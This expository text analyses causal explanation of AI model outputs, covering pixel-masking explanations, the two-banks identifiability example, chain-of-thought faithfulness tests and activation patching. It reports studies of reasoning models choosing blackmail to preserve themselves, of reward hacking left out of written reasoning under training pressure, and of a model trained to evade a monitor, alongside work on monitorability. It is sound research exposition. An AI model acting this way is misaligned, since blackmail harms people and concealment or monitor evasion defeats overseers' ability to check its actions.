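Whether a model's outputs are enough to identify the cause of an answer depends on what we include in the causal model. If it contains only the inputs and the answer, and no input influences another, then a complete table of inputs and answers is the whole causal model, and we can in principle settle every causal claim about it by querying the model. If we also include the steps between input and answer, two models can give the same answer to every possible input and still differ in what caused one of those answers.

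### Causal models with only inputs and an answer

In the simpler setting, where no input affects another, the three strengths of sufficiency coincide, and actual causes, as Beckers defines them, are the members of minimal sufficient sets (those with no unnecessary members). The different readings of "the answer would have changed" also coincide, because changing one input leaves the others as they were, whether or not we hold them fixed. In the loan example, the readings differ only because income affects savings. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 falls short of the required total. If we hold the savings fixed, the applicant needs an income of just over 100,000. If we let savings rise with income, just over 85,000 is enough.

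The witness in the modified Halpern-Pearl definition therefore no longer matters. An actual cause is then a minimal answer-changing set, which is a set of factors that can alter the answer if we change all of them, but not if we change only some.

Halpern's definition of a sufficient cause also becomes simpler. It requires the cited events to guarantee the outcome, and at least one of them to be an actual cause or part of one. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, prove that the second requirement follows from the rest of the definition if there is a set of variables such that:

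- none of the variables influences another
- every combination of their values occurs in some context
- the set includes every variable that directly affects the outcome
- some combination of their values prevents the outcome
- the cited events all concern variables in the set

The cited events guarantee the outcome if they all stay in place, so any set of changes that would prevent the outcome must change at least one of them. When such a set is minimal, the events it changes are together an actual cause, so at least one cited event is part of an actual cause.

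The result can fail if one variable influences another. In Chockler and Halpern's counterexample, *A* copies *B*, and the outcome occurs if either is 1. *B* could be a threat in a message, and *A* a detector that responds to it. The detector's response guarantees a flag, but switching off the detector alone doesn't prevent the flag, because the threat also triggers it directly. Removing the threat prevents the flag by both routes. The threat is therefore an actual cause, and the detector's response is neither a cause nor part of one.

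Minimal sufficient sets and minimal answer-changing sets are closely related. The table shows both for a message that contains a threat and an insult.

| Rule | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal answer-changing sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Threat or insult" | {threat}, {insult} | {threat, insult} |
| "Threat and insult" | {threat, insult} | {threat}, {insult} |

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev et al., 2020) proves that the minimal sufficient sets of factors are the minimal "hitting sets" of the minimal answer-changing sets, and vice versa. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. If a sufficient set shared no factor with some answer-changing set, we could change the answer while keeping all the sufficient factors, which is impossible. Conversely, if a set of factors hits every answer-changing set, changing the remaining factors cannot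 alter the answer, so the set is sufficient.

*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives a slightly less symmetrical example with three features. The minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {3}, and the minimal answer-changing sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Feature 3 alone hits both answer-changing sets. Without it, we need feature 1 to hit the first and feature 2 to hit the second.

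A factor therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal answer-changing set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. So complete tests of necessity and sufficiency find the same factors but group them differently. The definitions of actual cause also agree more closely in this setting. A factor is a cause under Beckers's definition exactly when it is a cause, or part of one, under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

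### Finding causes by hiding pixels

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use this setting in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* to explain classifiers without looking inside them. Their tool, ReX, has one variable for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. The output is 1 if the classifier still gives the image its original label. The pixels in a photograph are correlated, but they meet the independence condition because masking one doesn't change the others.

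An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the original label when all the others are masked. ReX searches for one as follows:

1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and queries the classifier with different combinations of them visible.
2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1). Here *k* is the smallest number of rectangles it has to mask, while keeping the label, before masking this one as well would change the label.
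3. It takes the smallest combination that kept the label, divides its rectangles in the same way, and repeats the process until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all have the same responsibility.
4. It does all this from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results.
5. It starts from a fully masked image and reveals pixels in order of responsibility until the label returns.

The number of queries ReX makes grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels. Finding an exactly minimal set is intractable in general, so ReX's explanations may contain some unnecessary pixels. For the classifier ResNet50 on the ImageNet collection of photographs, they covered 3.3% of the image on average, compared with 6.5% for LIME, another black-box tool, and 4.9% for Grad-CAM, which reads the network's internal layers. For a vision transformer, ReX's explanations covered 16.9% of the image.

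Chockler and colleagues prove that an exact explanation of this kind corresponds to an actual cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. If the fully masked image has a different label from the original, the masking of the explanation's pixels is an actual cause of the masked image not getting the original label. This doesn't show that those pixels were necessary for the full image's label. One picture of a starfish had four separate explanations, so masking any one of them would leave three others that are each sufficient for the label.

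The explanations are also sufficient only against a masked background. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a set of pixels from a photograph that was enough for the label "ladybug". When they revealed a few more of its pixels (the paper gives both 10 and 20), the label changed to a young newt, although the whole photograph was labeled "ladybug". They therefore define another kind of explanation that must work against a range of backgrounds, and prove that these explanations are the same as minimal sufficient sets if the range includes every possible input.

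Kelly and Chockler point out that all these explanations depend only on the classifier's outputs. If someone shifts the input values and adjusts the first layer to compensate, the explanation stays the same, whereas some methods that use the network's internals give a different one. This is an advantage if the internal change is irrelevant, but it also means ReX can't distinguish two networks that give the same outputs for different reasons.

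### Two banks that make the same decisions

Urbaniak and colleagues describe the Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks credit scores only for male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies for a loan and the bank refuses. We can call this Bank A and write its policy as two equations:

*F* = *G* and not *C*  *L* = *G* and not *F*

*G* is 1 if the applicant is a man, *C* is 1 if the applicant has good credit, *F* is 1 if the applicant fails the credit check, and *L* is 1 if the bank grants the loan.

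We can also construct a mirror image, Bank B, which is not in their paper. It looks at gender only if the applicant has good credit:

*H* = *C* and not *G*  *L* = *C* and not *H*

*H* is 1 if the applicant fails the gender check.

The two banks make the same decision about every applicant. Bank A refuses all women and lends to men with good credit. Bank B refuses everyone with bad credit and lends only to the men among the remaining applicants. For both banks, *L* equals "*G* and *C*".

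But the banks refuse Alice for different reasons. Neither bank gets as far as its second check, so she fails neither check and *F* and *H* are both 0. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition lets us hold them at 0 while we change her gender or credit.

| Change to Alice's application | Second check | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender becomes male | Follows its equation | Refused | Refused |
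| Gender becomes male | Held at "not failed" | Loan | Refused |
| Credit becomes good | Follows its equation | Refused | Refused |
| Credit becomes good | Held at "not failed" | Refused | Loan |

At Bank A, her gender is an actual cause of the refusal, with *F* = 0 as the witness. Her credit is not, because Bank A refuses women whatever we hold fixed. At Bank B, her credit is an actual cause and her gender is not. The causes at each bank are the same under the definitions proposed by Beckers and by Lee and Bareinboim, so the difference between the banks is not peculiar to the Halpern-Pearl definition.

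A tester cannot discover this difference through black-box queries, even by choosing each query in light of the previous answers. Both banks give the same answer to the first query, so the tester sends both the same second query, and so on. The tester ends up with the same record for both banks and has no basis for giving different verdicts, so any definite answer to "was it gender or credit?" will be wrong for one of them. In statistical terms, the actual cause is not identifiable from queries, because it differs between two models that fit all the data. Response times might reveal that Bank A skips the credit check for women, but a black-box query returns only the output.

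An outside observer sees that being a woman and having bad credit are each sufficient for a refusal. If we leave out the second check, both therefore count as causes for Beckers, and under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition they form one joint cause. Shapley values can't separate them either. If half of all applicants are men and, independently, half have good credit, Alice's gender and her credit each lower the probability of a loan by 1/8. But the self-explanation "I refused because the applicant is a woman" would be true at Bank A and false at Bank B.

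The causes of refusal differ between the banks only for applicants like Alice, who have two factors that are each enough for refusal. A man with bad credit would get a loan from either bank if he had good credit, and a woman with good credit would get one if she were a man. His credit and her sex are therefore but-for causes of their refusals. Queries can reveal such causes, and a single but-for cause is an actual cause whatever steps the model takes internally.

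### When preemption looks like a switch

The rock-throwing story has the same form as a switch if we treat Billy's throw as fixed and leave out which rock hit the bottle. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that any definition that excludes switches as causes must also exclude Suzy's throw in this reduced model.

A similar ambiguity arises if a tester can change only the gender on Alice's application. Bank A refuses her either way. So would a bank that uses gender only to decide which of two clerks handles the application, if both clerks refuse everyone with bad credit. Gender produced the refusal at Bank A, but at the bank with two clerks it only determined which clerk refused her. Changing the credit entry as well would distinguish these two banks, because the clerks would lend to a woman with good credit and Bank A would not. It still would not distinguish Bank A from Bank B.

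Even including the intermediate steps does not always settle what caused the outcome. Suppose Billy holds back because he sees Suzy throw, and her rock breaks the bottle. Lee and Bareinboim say this case has the structure of a switch, because her decision determines which of them throws. Their definition therefore does not count her throw as a cause, which many people will find hard to accept.

Describing the outcome in more detail, as in the file-server example, can also distinguish preemption from a switch. For example, a bank could print the reason for each refusal. But the printed reason would be a self-explanation, so we would still need to check whether it was true.

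### Does a difference matter if no input reveals it?

Someone might reply that the difference between the banks is unimportant. Replacing Bank A with Bank B would leave no applicant better or worse off. Both banks would also tell Alice that she would need to be a man with good credit to get a loan. The banks differ only in the order of two checks, which a programmer might swap to make the program run faster.

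This objection is convincing if we only want to predict an unchanged model's answers, because the table of inputs and answers already lists them. There are three replies to it, and they support different conclusions.

First, real tests never cover all inputs. The banks have only four possible inputs, but nobody can try every prompt on a language model. Suppose an applicant leaves the credit field blank. Bank A can refuse a woman without looking at that field, whereas Bank B has to ask for the missing information. A tester who submitted only complete applications would never find this difference. The ladybug explanation had a similar problem, since it worked on a masked background but failed when a few more pixels were visible.

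Knowing a model's internal steps can therefore help us find differences in behavior that our tests missed. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, which concerns models that agree on every input, including untested ones.

The second reply is that developers edit and retrain models. Suppose both banks remove their second check, which fixes *F* and *H* at 0. Bank A then lends to all men, and Bank B lends to everyone with good credit.

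| Applicant | Both banks before the edit | Bank A after | Bank B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, good credit | Loan | Loan | Loan |
| Man, bad credit | Refused | Loan | Refused |
| Woman, good credit | Refused | Refused | Loan |
| Woman, bad credit | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The same edit makes Bank A decide by gender alone and the other bank ignore gender. We made this edit when we used *F* = 0 and *H* = 0 as witnesses. So the claim that gender caused Alice's refusal at Bank A means in practice that, once the second check is removed, changing her gender is enough to get her a loan.

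Beckers gives an example of a safeguard hiding a danger. A short circuit starts a fire in an office building, the sprinklers go off, and the building survives. As long as the sprinklers work, the building survives whether or not there is a fire, just as a fireproof building would. But the sprinklers could fail, or someone could sabotage them, and then a fire would burn down the office building but not the fireproof one.

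This reply shows that models with identical behaviour today can behave differently after the same change. That matters to developers and to anyone who relies on a model that is regularly updated, but less to someone using a model that will never change. The effects of retraining are also harder to predict than those of removing a check. Two networks with the same outputs but different weights may respond differently to the same training, but the changes in their behaviour need not correspond to any step we can identify.

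The third reply is that fairness and responsibility can depend on how a decision came about. Urbaniak and colleagues mention a victim whom one attacker stabs and another poisons. The victim dies of the stabbing before the poison takes effect, so only the stabber killed the victim, although either attack would have been fatal. The two banks are a less clear example, because queries already show that both discriminate. Each refuses a woman with good credit and would lend to her if she were a man. The internal steps still matter for Alice's own complaint, because Bank A refused her because of her gender, while Bank B never considered her gender.

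In Billy and Cindy's hiring process, one rejects religious applicants and the other rejects everyone else, so nobody is hired. A company with a hiring freeze also hires nobody, so no set of test applications would distinguish the two. Beckers proposes that a process is fair only if a protected characteristic, such as religion, never causes the outcome entirely through unfair paths. By this standard, the hiring freeze is fair and Billy and Cindy's process is not. Both would pass tests of whether the outcome depends on religion, even tests that consider only unfair paths.

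But that verdict depends on how we define a cause. Billy and Cindy's process has the same equations as Lee and Bareinboim's light switch, with religion as the switch and the two rejections as the circuits. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, religion is not a cause of the applicant's rejection, although it is a cause of the more specific outcome "rejected by Billy". Someone who wants to call the process unfair on causal grounds must therefore either use a definition that counts religion as a cause of the rejection or ask who rejected the applicant.

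Unlike the other two replies, this one applies even to models that agree on every input and will never change. It assumes that people can legitimately complain about why they were rejected, even if they would have been rejected anyway. Someone who judges a hiring process only by who gets a job can deny this, but would then have to accept that Billy and Cindy's process is as fair as a hiring freeze.

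## Written reasoning as a cause of the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the text may describe what influenced the answer, and it may also be a cause of the answer. Either can be true without the other, and Siegel and colleagues' "causal" faithfulness requires both.

Suppose a moderation model receives a threatening message, writes "This contains a threat, so I should flag it", and flags it. If the network had detected the threat before writing and would have flagged the message whatever it wrote, the text accurately describes the reason for the flag but didn't cause it. Now suppose the message is a harmless "See you soon" from someone whose name the model associates with crime. The model writes that the phrase sounds menacing and flags the message. It would have let the message through if it had written nothing, so the text caused the flag, but it leaves out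 the name that led the model to write it.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction. It calls reasoning "post-hoc" if the model writes it after the answer is settled. Such reasoning can still be faithful, and reasoning that affects the answer can be unfaithful.

### Two routes from question to answer

The causal graph has a route through the text and a route around it:

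question → written reasoning → answer

question → answer

As equations, this is:

*R* = *f*(*Q*, *U*₁)  *A* = *g*(*Q*, *R*, *U*₂)

*Q* is the question, *R* is the written reasoning, *A* is the answer, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the random numbers used in sampling. In the examples above, the threat affected the answer only directly, and the sender's name affected it only through the written reasoning.

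In an ordinary language model, the second equation is complete. The network can recompute all its activations from the words so far, so no hidden state from writing *R* survives apart from the words themselves. A tester can therefore carry out do(*R* = *r*) by replacing the reasoning and letting the model answer, without changing the network's internals.

To do this, the tester has to put text into the model's reasoning and let the model continue from it, so a black-box query is not enough. Anyone can insert text this way with an open-weight model, but many commercial providers do not let users see or edit the full reasoning.

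| Edit | What it tests | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Necessity of the removed steps. If the answer stays the same, the question and the remaining steps were enough | Read the reasoning, shorten it and ask for an answer |
| Insert an error | Necessity of the correct step, compared with a wrong one | Edit a step and let the model continue |
| Paraphrase | Necessity of the exact wording | Replace the reasoning |
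| Replace the text with filler | Necessity of the content, with the length unchanged | Replace the reasoning |
| Resample one step | Necessity of the step, compared with what the model would otherwise have written | Restart the model many times from a chosen point |
| Move the reasoning to a different prompt | Sufficiency of the text without whatever the new prompt leaves out | Insert the reasoning after a prompt that did not produce it |

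### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Lanham and colleagues tried the first four edits on a model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for each question, which averaged four sentences long.

The effect of the written reasoning varied widely across tasks. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, which the model answered correctly 82% to 96% of the time without reasoning. It changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, where accuracy without reasoning was 28%.

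Written reasoning can influence answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but truncating it changed the answers more than on any other set except the algebra problems. The reasoning must have turned right answers into wrong ones nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones.

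The researchers inserted errors by having another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and asked what share of the whole population own at least four. The original reasoning multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When 24% was changed to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from the error, calculated 6%, and chose the option 4.67%. The question still contained the correct figure, so on this occasion the model followed the altered reasoning rather than the question.

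Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, which counts against the model hiding useful information in its choice of words. When rows of dots replaced the reasoning, the model was no more accurate than when it answered immediately, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Both results are for average accuracy, and individual answers could have changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

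*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts the tests to single answers. It replaces everything after a given step with filler. If the answer stays the same, it classifies the later steps as unfaithful. But this shows only that those steps were unnecessary, and they may still accurately describe what influenced the answer.

### Unnecessary but still a cause

Reasoning can also be unnecessary but still produce the answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" after writing its reasoning, and still answers "yes" when we delete the reasoning. It might be a "text-first" model, which adopts the conclusion of its reasoning and works out an answer directly only if there is no reasoning. Or it could be a "direct-first" model, which works out an answer directly and uses the reasoning only if that fails. In both models one route preempts the other, as Suzy's rock preempted Billy's.

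| Change | Text-first model | Direct-first model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the reasoning and keep the unused route switched off | No | Yes |

In the last row, the text-first model does not use the direct route, and the direct-first model does not use the text. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the presence of the reasoning is therefore an actual cause of the text-first model's answer but not of the direct-first model's. Deleting the text alone cannot reveal this difference. We would also have to block the direct route, which requires access to the model's internals.

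Inserting an error into the written reasoning gives a little more information. If the answer flips from "yes" to "no", it depended on the reasoning supporting "yes" rather than "no", and we can rule out a model that ignores its text whenever it has a direct answer. But the answer would also flip if the model relied on its direct answer and only checked the text for objections, even though the original text raised no objection and contributed nothing. If the answer doesn't flip, the model may have ignored the text, or noticed the error and corrected it.

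### Resampling one sentence

Modern reasoning models write many sentences before answering. One way to find out which of them mattered is to stop the model after each sentence and force it to answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, point out that this underrates early sentences. A plan may lead to the right answer only through a calculation the model hasn't done yet, so an answer forced straight after the plan will show no improvement.

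Their alternative is to let the model finish. For each sentence, they generate 100 continuations that include it and 100 in which the model writes something else at that point. They discard replacements that mean nearly the same thing and compare the two distributions of final answers:

importance = *D*(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with the sentence)

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Matton and colleagues also used to measure a concept's effect. This is a necessity test in which the model itself supplies the alternative, so the edit is less likely to look out of place.

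The researchers applied it to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning for each, averaging 144 sentences. Calculations looked most important when the model was forced to answer, but with resampling the most important sentences set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step.

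In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It began by multiplying five digits by four, which gives 20. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily until the thirteenth sentence, where the model switched to converting the number to decimal first, and then rose sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which needs only 19 binary digits. Forcing the model to answer did not reveal that this sentence was important.

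Bogdan and colleagues also measured links between sentences by blocking the model's attention to one sentence while it processed later ones, which requires access to the model's internals. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effect on a later one, while resampling also includes effects through the sentences in between.

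They acknowledge that their analysis does not fully handle overdetermination between sentences. The model may also restate the replaced idea a few lines later.

### When the model repeats a deleted idea

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with repetition by resampling each time a removed sentence's idea returns. They define a sentence's "resilience" as the number of attempts needed to get rid of its idea. They measure the sentence's effect using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

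One study tested four reasoning models in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone, apparently to preserve itself. For each model, it examined 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. Some contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These sentences were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

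Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are closer to rationalizations than to causes, and that this casts doubt on self-preservation as the motive. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, but the second goes further than the test allows. The researchers removed the statement from the reasoning but left the threat to the model's survival in the prompt. A concern for survival could still have influenced the decision without passing through the written reasoning, or by shaping other sentences in it. To test that, they would have to change the prompt so that the model's survival is no longer at stake.

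The planning sentences appear important partly because the method discards every continuation in which a blackmail plan reappears, which also removes many that would have ended in blackmail.

In the same study, the researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into the model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or another run, changed the final decision very little, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Handwritten sentences failed to affect the next few words 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. An unchanged answer after a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is irrelevant.

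### Pruning by necessity and sufficiency

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply Pearl's probabilities to individual steps. Their probability of necessity and sufficiency is:

PNS = *P*(*A*ₛ = *y*, *A*ₛ′ ≠ *y*)

Here, *s* is the original reasoning, *s*′ is the reasoning with one step replaced and the rest rewritten to follow from it, and *y* is the correct answer. PNS is the probability that the model would answer correctly given the original reasoning and incorrectly given the altered version.

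PNS is normally known only within limits, but Yu and colleagues prove that it has an exact value if the original reasoning always leads to the correct answer:

PNS = 1 − *P*(correct answer with the altered reasoning)

Tian and Pearl's bounds give the same result. If answers with the original reasoning are always correct, the lower and upper bounds both equal one minus the rate of correct answers with the altered reasoning.

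The researchers count the original reasoning as sufficient if it produces the correct answer once, which does not show that it always would. If the true rates of correct answers were 80% with the original reasoning and 30% with the altered version, the formula would give 0.7, the top of the possible range from 0.5 to 0.7. A second model scores the altered reasoning for both its coherence and its final answer, so the estimate is not purely a probability of answering correctly.

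The algorithm replaces each reasoning step in turn, generates several continuations that avoid the original idea, and keeps the original step only if its estimated PNS exceeds a threshold. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-72B when the model wrote its own replacements.

| Questions | Average steps, before and after | Average words, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
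| School mathematics (GSM-8k) | 8.1 → 2.0 | 113.8 → 26.6 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 3.7 → 3.0 | 109.2 → 90.4 | 69.7% → 74.5% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 9.2 → 5.1 | 281.8 → 169.4 | 82.6% → 87.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 12.5 → 12.3 | 531.3 → 522.7 | 16.7% → 23.3% |

On school mathematics, about three quarters of the steps were unnecessary. The algorithm prunes only reasoning that reached the correct answer, and little of the reasoning on competition problems did, so the results there don't show that nearly every step is necessary. The gains in accuracy are also hard to interpret, because the algorithm uses the correct answer to decide what to keep.

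A fairer test is whether training on pruned reasoning helps a model solve new problems. Yu and colleagues trained a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on 1,229 pruned examples. On MATH-500, its average number of steps fell from 77.2 to 33.1 and its accuracy rose slightly, from 76.4% to 78.2%. Training on the unpruned versions raised accuracy more, to 81.6%, but reduced the number of steps less, to 54.7.

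When the definition is used to explain a model's behavior, *y* should be changed to the answer the model actually gave, right or wrong, because users often want an explanation when the model made a mistake. Pruning can also remove useful information. A sentence like "this sender's name makes me suspicious" may be unnecessary for the flag but still be the most accurate description of what influenced it.

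### Reasoning that carries an unmentioned influence

Hint experiments have found many cases in which a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint that changed its answer. Macar and colleagues investigated whether such a hint can still affect the answer through the written reasoning. They gave the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favored one wrong option. They selected 40 questions on which the note made the model choose that option more often, by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached that option without mentioning the professor.

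They then removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the first sentence of the reasoning, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model chose the professor's option more often as they inserted more of the text, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The text was a cause of the answer even without the hint in the prompt, although it did not describe the hint's influence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". With the hint present, for example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often. That word often introduces a second look at an earlier step.

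The rising curve does not by itself measure the hint's contribution. The researchers selected reasoning that ended in the wrong option, and inserting more of any reasoning that leads to an option will tend to make that option more likely. A useful comparison would be reasoning that reached the same wrong option without a hint.

A similar process may occur in hiring. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a gender and ethnicity. Sentences describing a candidate as overqualified strongly reduced the chance of an interview, and the names affected which considerations the model wrote about. A reader of one such text would see a relevant objection and no mention of the name. They would need to compare many texts written for different names to detect the influence.

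### What changes the link between text and cause

Training can make a model's written reasoning less descriptive without reducing the behavior it should describe. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google analyzed a small training run, separate from any production model, to estimate the effect of training that puts direct pressure on written reasoning. The behavior was reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

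During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the change.

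The 61% figure does not mean that the model disclosed 61% fewer shortcuts. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89. If the 26% increase means that it took 126 at the end, it mentioned about 80 and left out 46. The number disclosed would then have fallen by only about 10%, while the number left out roughly quadrupled. The model may have mentioned many of the shortcuts it still disclosed more briefly or in milder terms.

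These figures show that the text described the model's behavior less well, but not whether it became less of a cause of that behavior. The model might have started taking shortcuts by the direct route, or its written reasoning might still have led to them without mentioning them, as it did with the professor's hint. Resampling the reasoning could help tell which happened.

Written reasoning is less necessary when a model has a stronger direct route from question to answer. Lanham and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023. On seven of their eight sets of questions, written reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, it mattered less for larger models and for easier sums.

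Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied the causes of this trend at OpenAI. They found that models reason better without writing when their base model has a lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately after initial training. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Lower perplexity and these architectural changes strengthen the direct route in the causal graph, while the two kinds of training make it easier for the written reasoning to differ from what influenced the answer.

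Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well someone can monitor a model through its reasoning, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also collects evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe tests of unreleased models at the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

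A model's written reasoning can be accurate even if the model could have answered without it, and a text-first model would still use that reasoning. But a model that can do a step internally can leave it out of the text without performing worse, whereas a model that has to write the step down can't. Mayne and colleagues expect self-explanations to become less causal as models do more reasoning in a single pass through the network. They therefore want researchers to test explanations for accuracy whether or not they caused the answer.

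Some evidence suggests that the trend might be slowed or reversed. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) train models with a reward for reasoning that is informative about their own output. This improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, including one trained to evade a monitor. In models without this problem, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. However, the reward measures statistical association, so reasoning that only states an answer the model has already reached could score as well as reasoning that determines the answer.

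## Tests that intervene inside the model

To separate reasoning that determines an answer from reasoning that only reports one, a tester has to block the model's direct route from question to answer, and that means changing its activations. The usual technique is activation patching, which overwrites some activations in one run of the model with activations saved from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

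1. Choose two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose a part of the network to test, such as the output of one layer.
3. Run the Louvre prompt and save the activations of that part.
4. Run the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the same part with the saved activations.
5. See how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
6. Repeat for other parts of the network.

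If the output changes a lot, the chosen part carries information about the landmark. The second prompt determines what the test can detect. Activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model stores the prompt's language, and those from "The Colosseum is in the country of" would show where it stores which fact the prompt asks for. A patching result therefore involves a contrast between two prompts, just as a why-question involves a contrast.

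The result also depends on how we measure the output. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to compare the logits of the two answers, which are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. If we record only whether the answer changes, a large contribution can look irrelevant because it was not enough to change the answer.

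### AND gates and OR gates

Call the run whose answer we want to explain "clean" and the run with the altered prompt "corrupted". Patching can go in either direction:

- Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. If this restores the original answer, the activation was sufficient to restore it.
- Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. If this breaks the original answer, the clean activation was necessary to maintain it.

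*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, labels the two directions the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the directions are not symmetric, and show this with a circuit (a group of components that together perform a task) of three components. *A* and *B* feed into *C*, and only *C* affects the output directly.

In the moderation model, *A* could detect a threat, *B* could detect an insult, and *C* could combine the two. The model flags the clean message, which contains both a threat and an insult. The corrupted message contains neither.

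| Patch | *C* = *A* and *B* | *C* = *A* or *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Clean *A* into the corrupted run | No flag | Flag |
| Clean *B* into the corrupted run | No flag | Flag |
| Clean *C* into the corrupted run | Flag | Flag |
| Corrupted *A* into the clean run | No flag | Flag |
| Corrupted *B* into the clean run | No flag | Flag |
| Corrupted *C* into the clean run | No flag | No flag |

For the AND gate, noising finds all three components, but denoising finds only *C*, because restoring one detector leaves the other corrupted. For the OR gate, denoising finds all three and noising finds only *C*. Someone who used only noising or only denoising would conclude that one of these models has no threat detector.

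"Sufficient" has a weak meaning here. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The model normally needs the head and both words to produce "Prize", but denoising the neuron alone restores it, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. A late component can pass the test for this reason alone, so passing does not show that it did most of the computation or that it would be enough to produce the answer for other prompts.

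### Redundant components

Most researchers who look for circuits remove or replace one component at a time. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this method systematically misses redundant causes. Suppose two neurons can each raise a third neuron's activation to 9 alone, and together they raise it to 10. Removing either one lowers the activation by only 1. A researcher who keeps only components with an effect of at least 2 will discard both, although the activation would fall sharply if both were removed.

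Mueller points out that networks contain a lot of redundancy, since developers can often remove many of their parts without much loss of performance. But Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so each one still makes a measurable difference.

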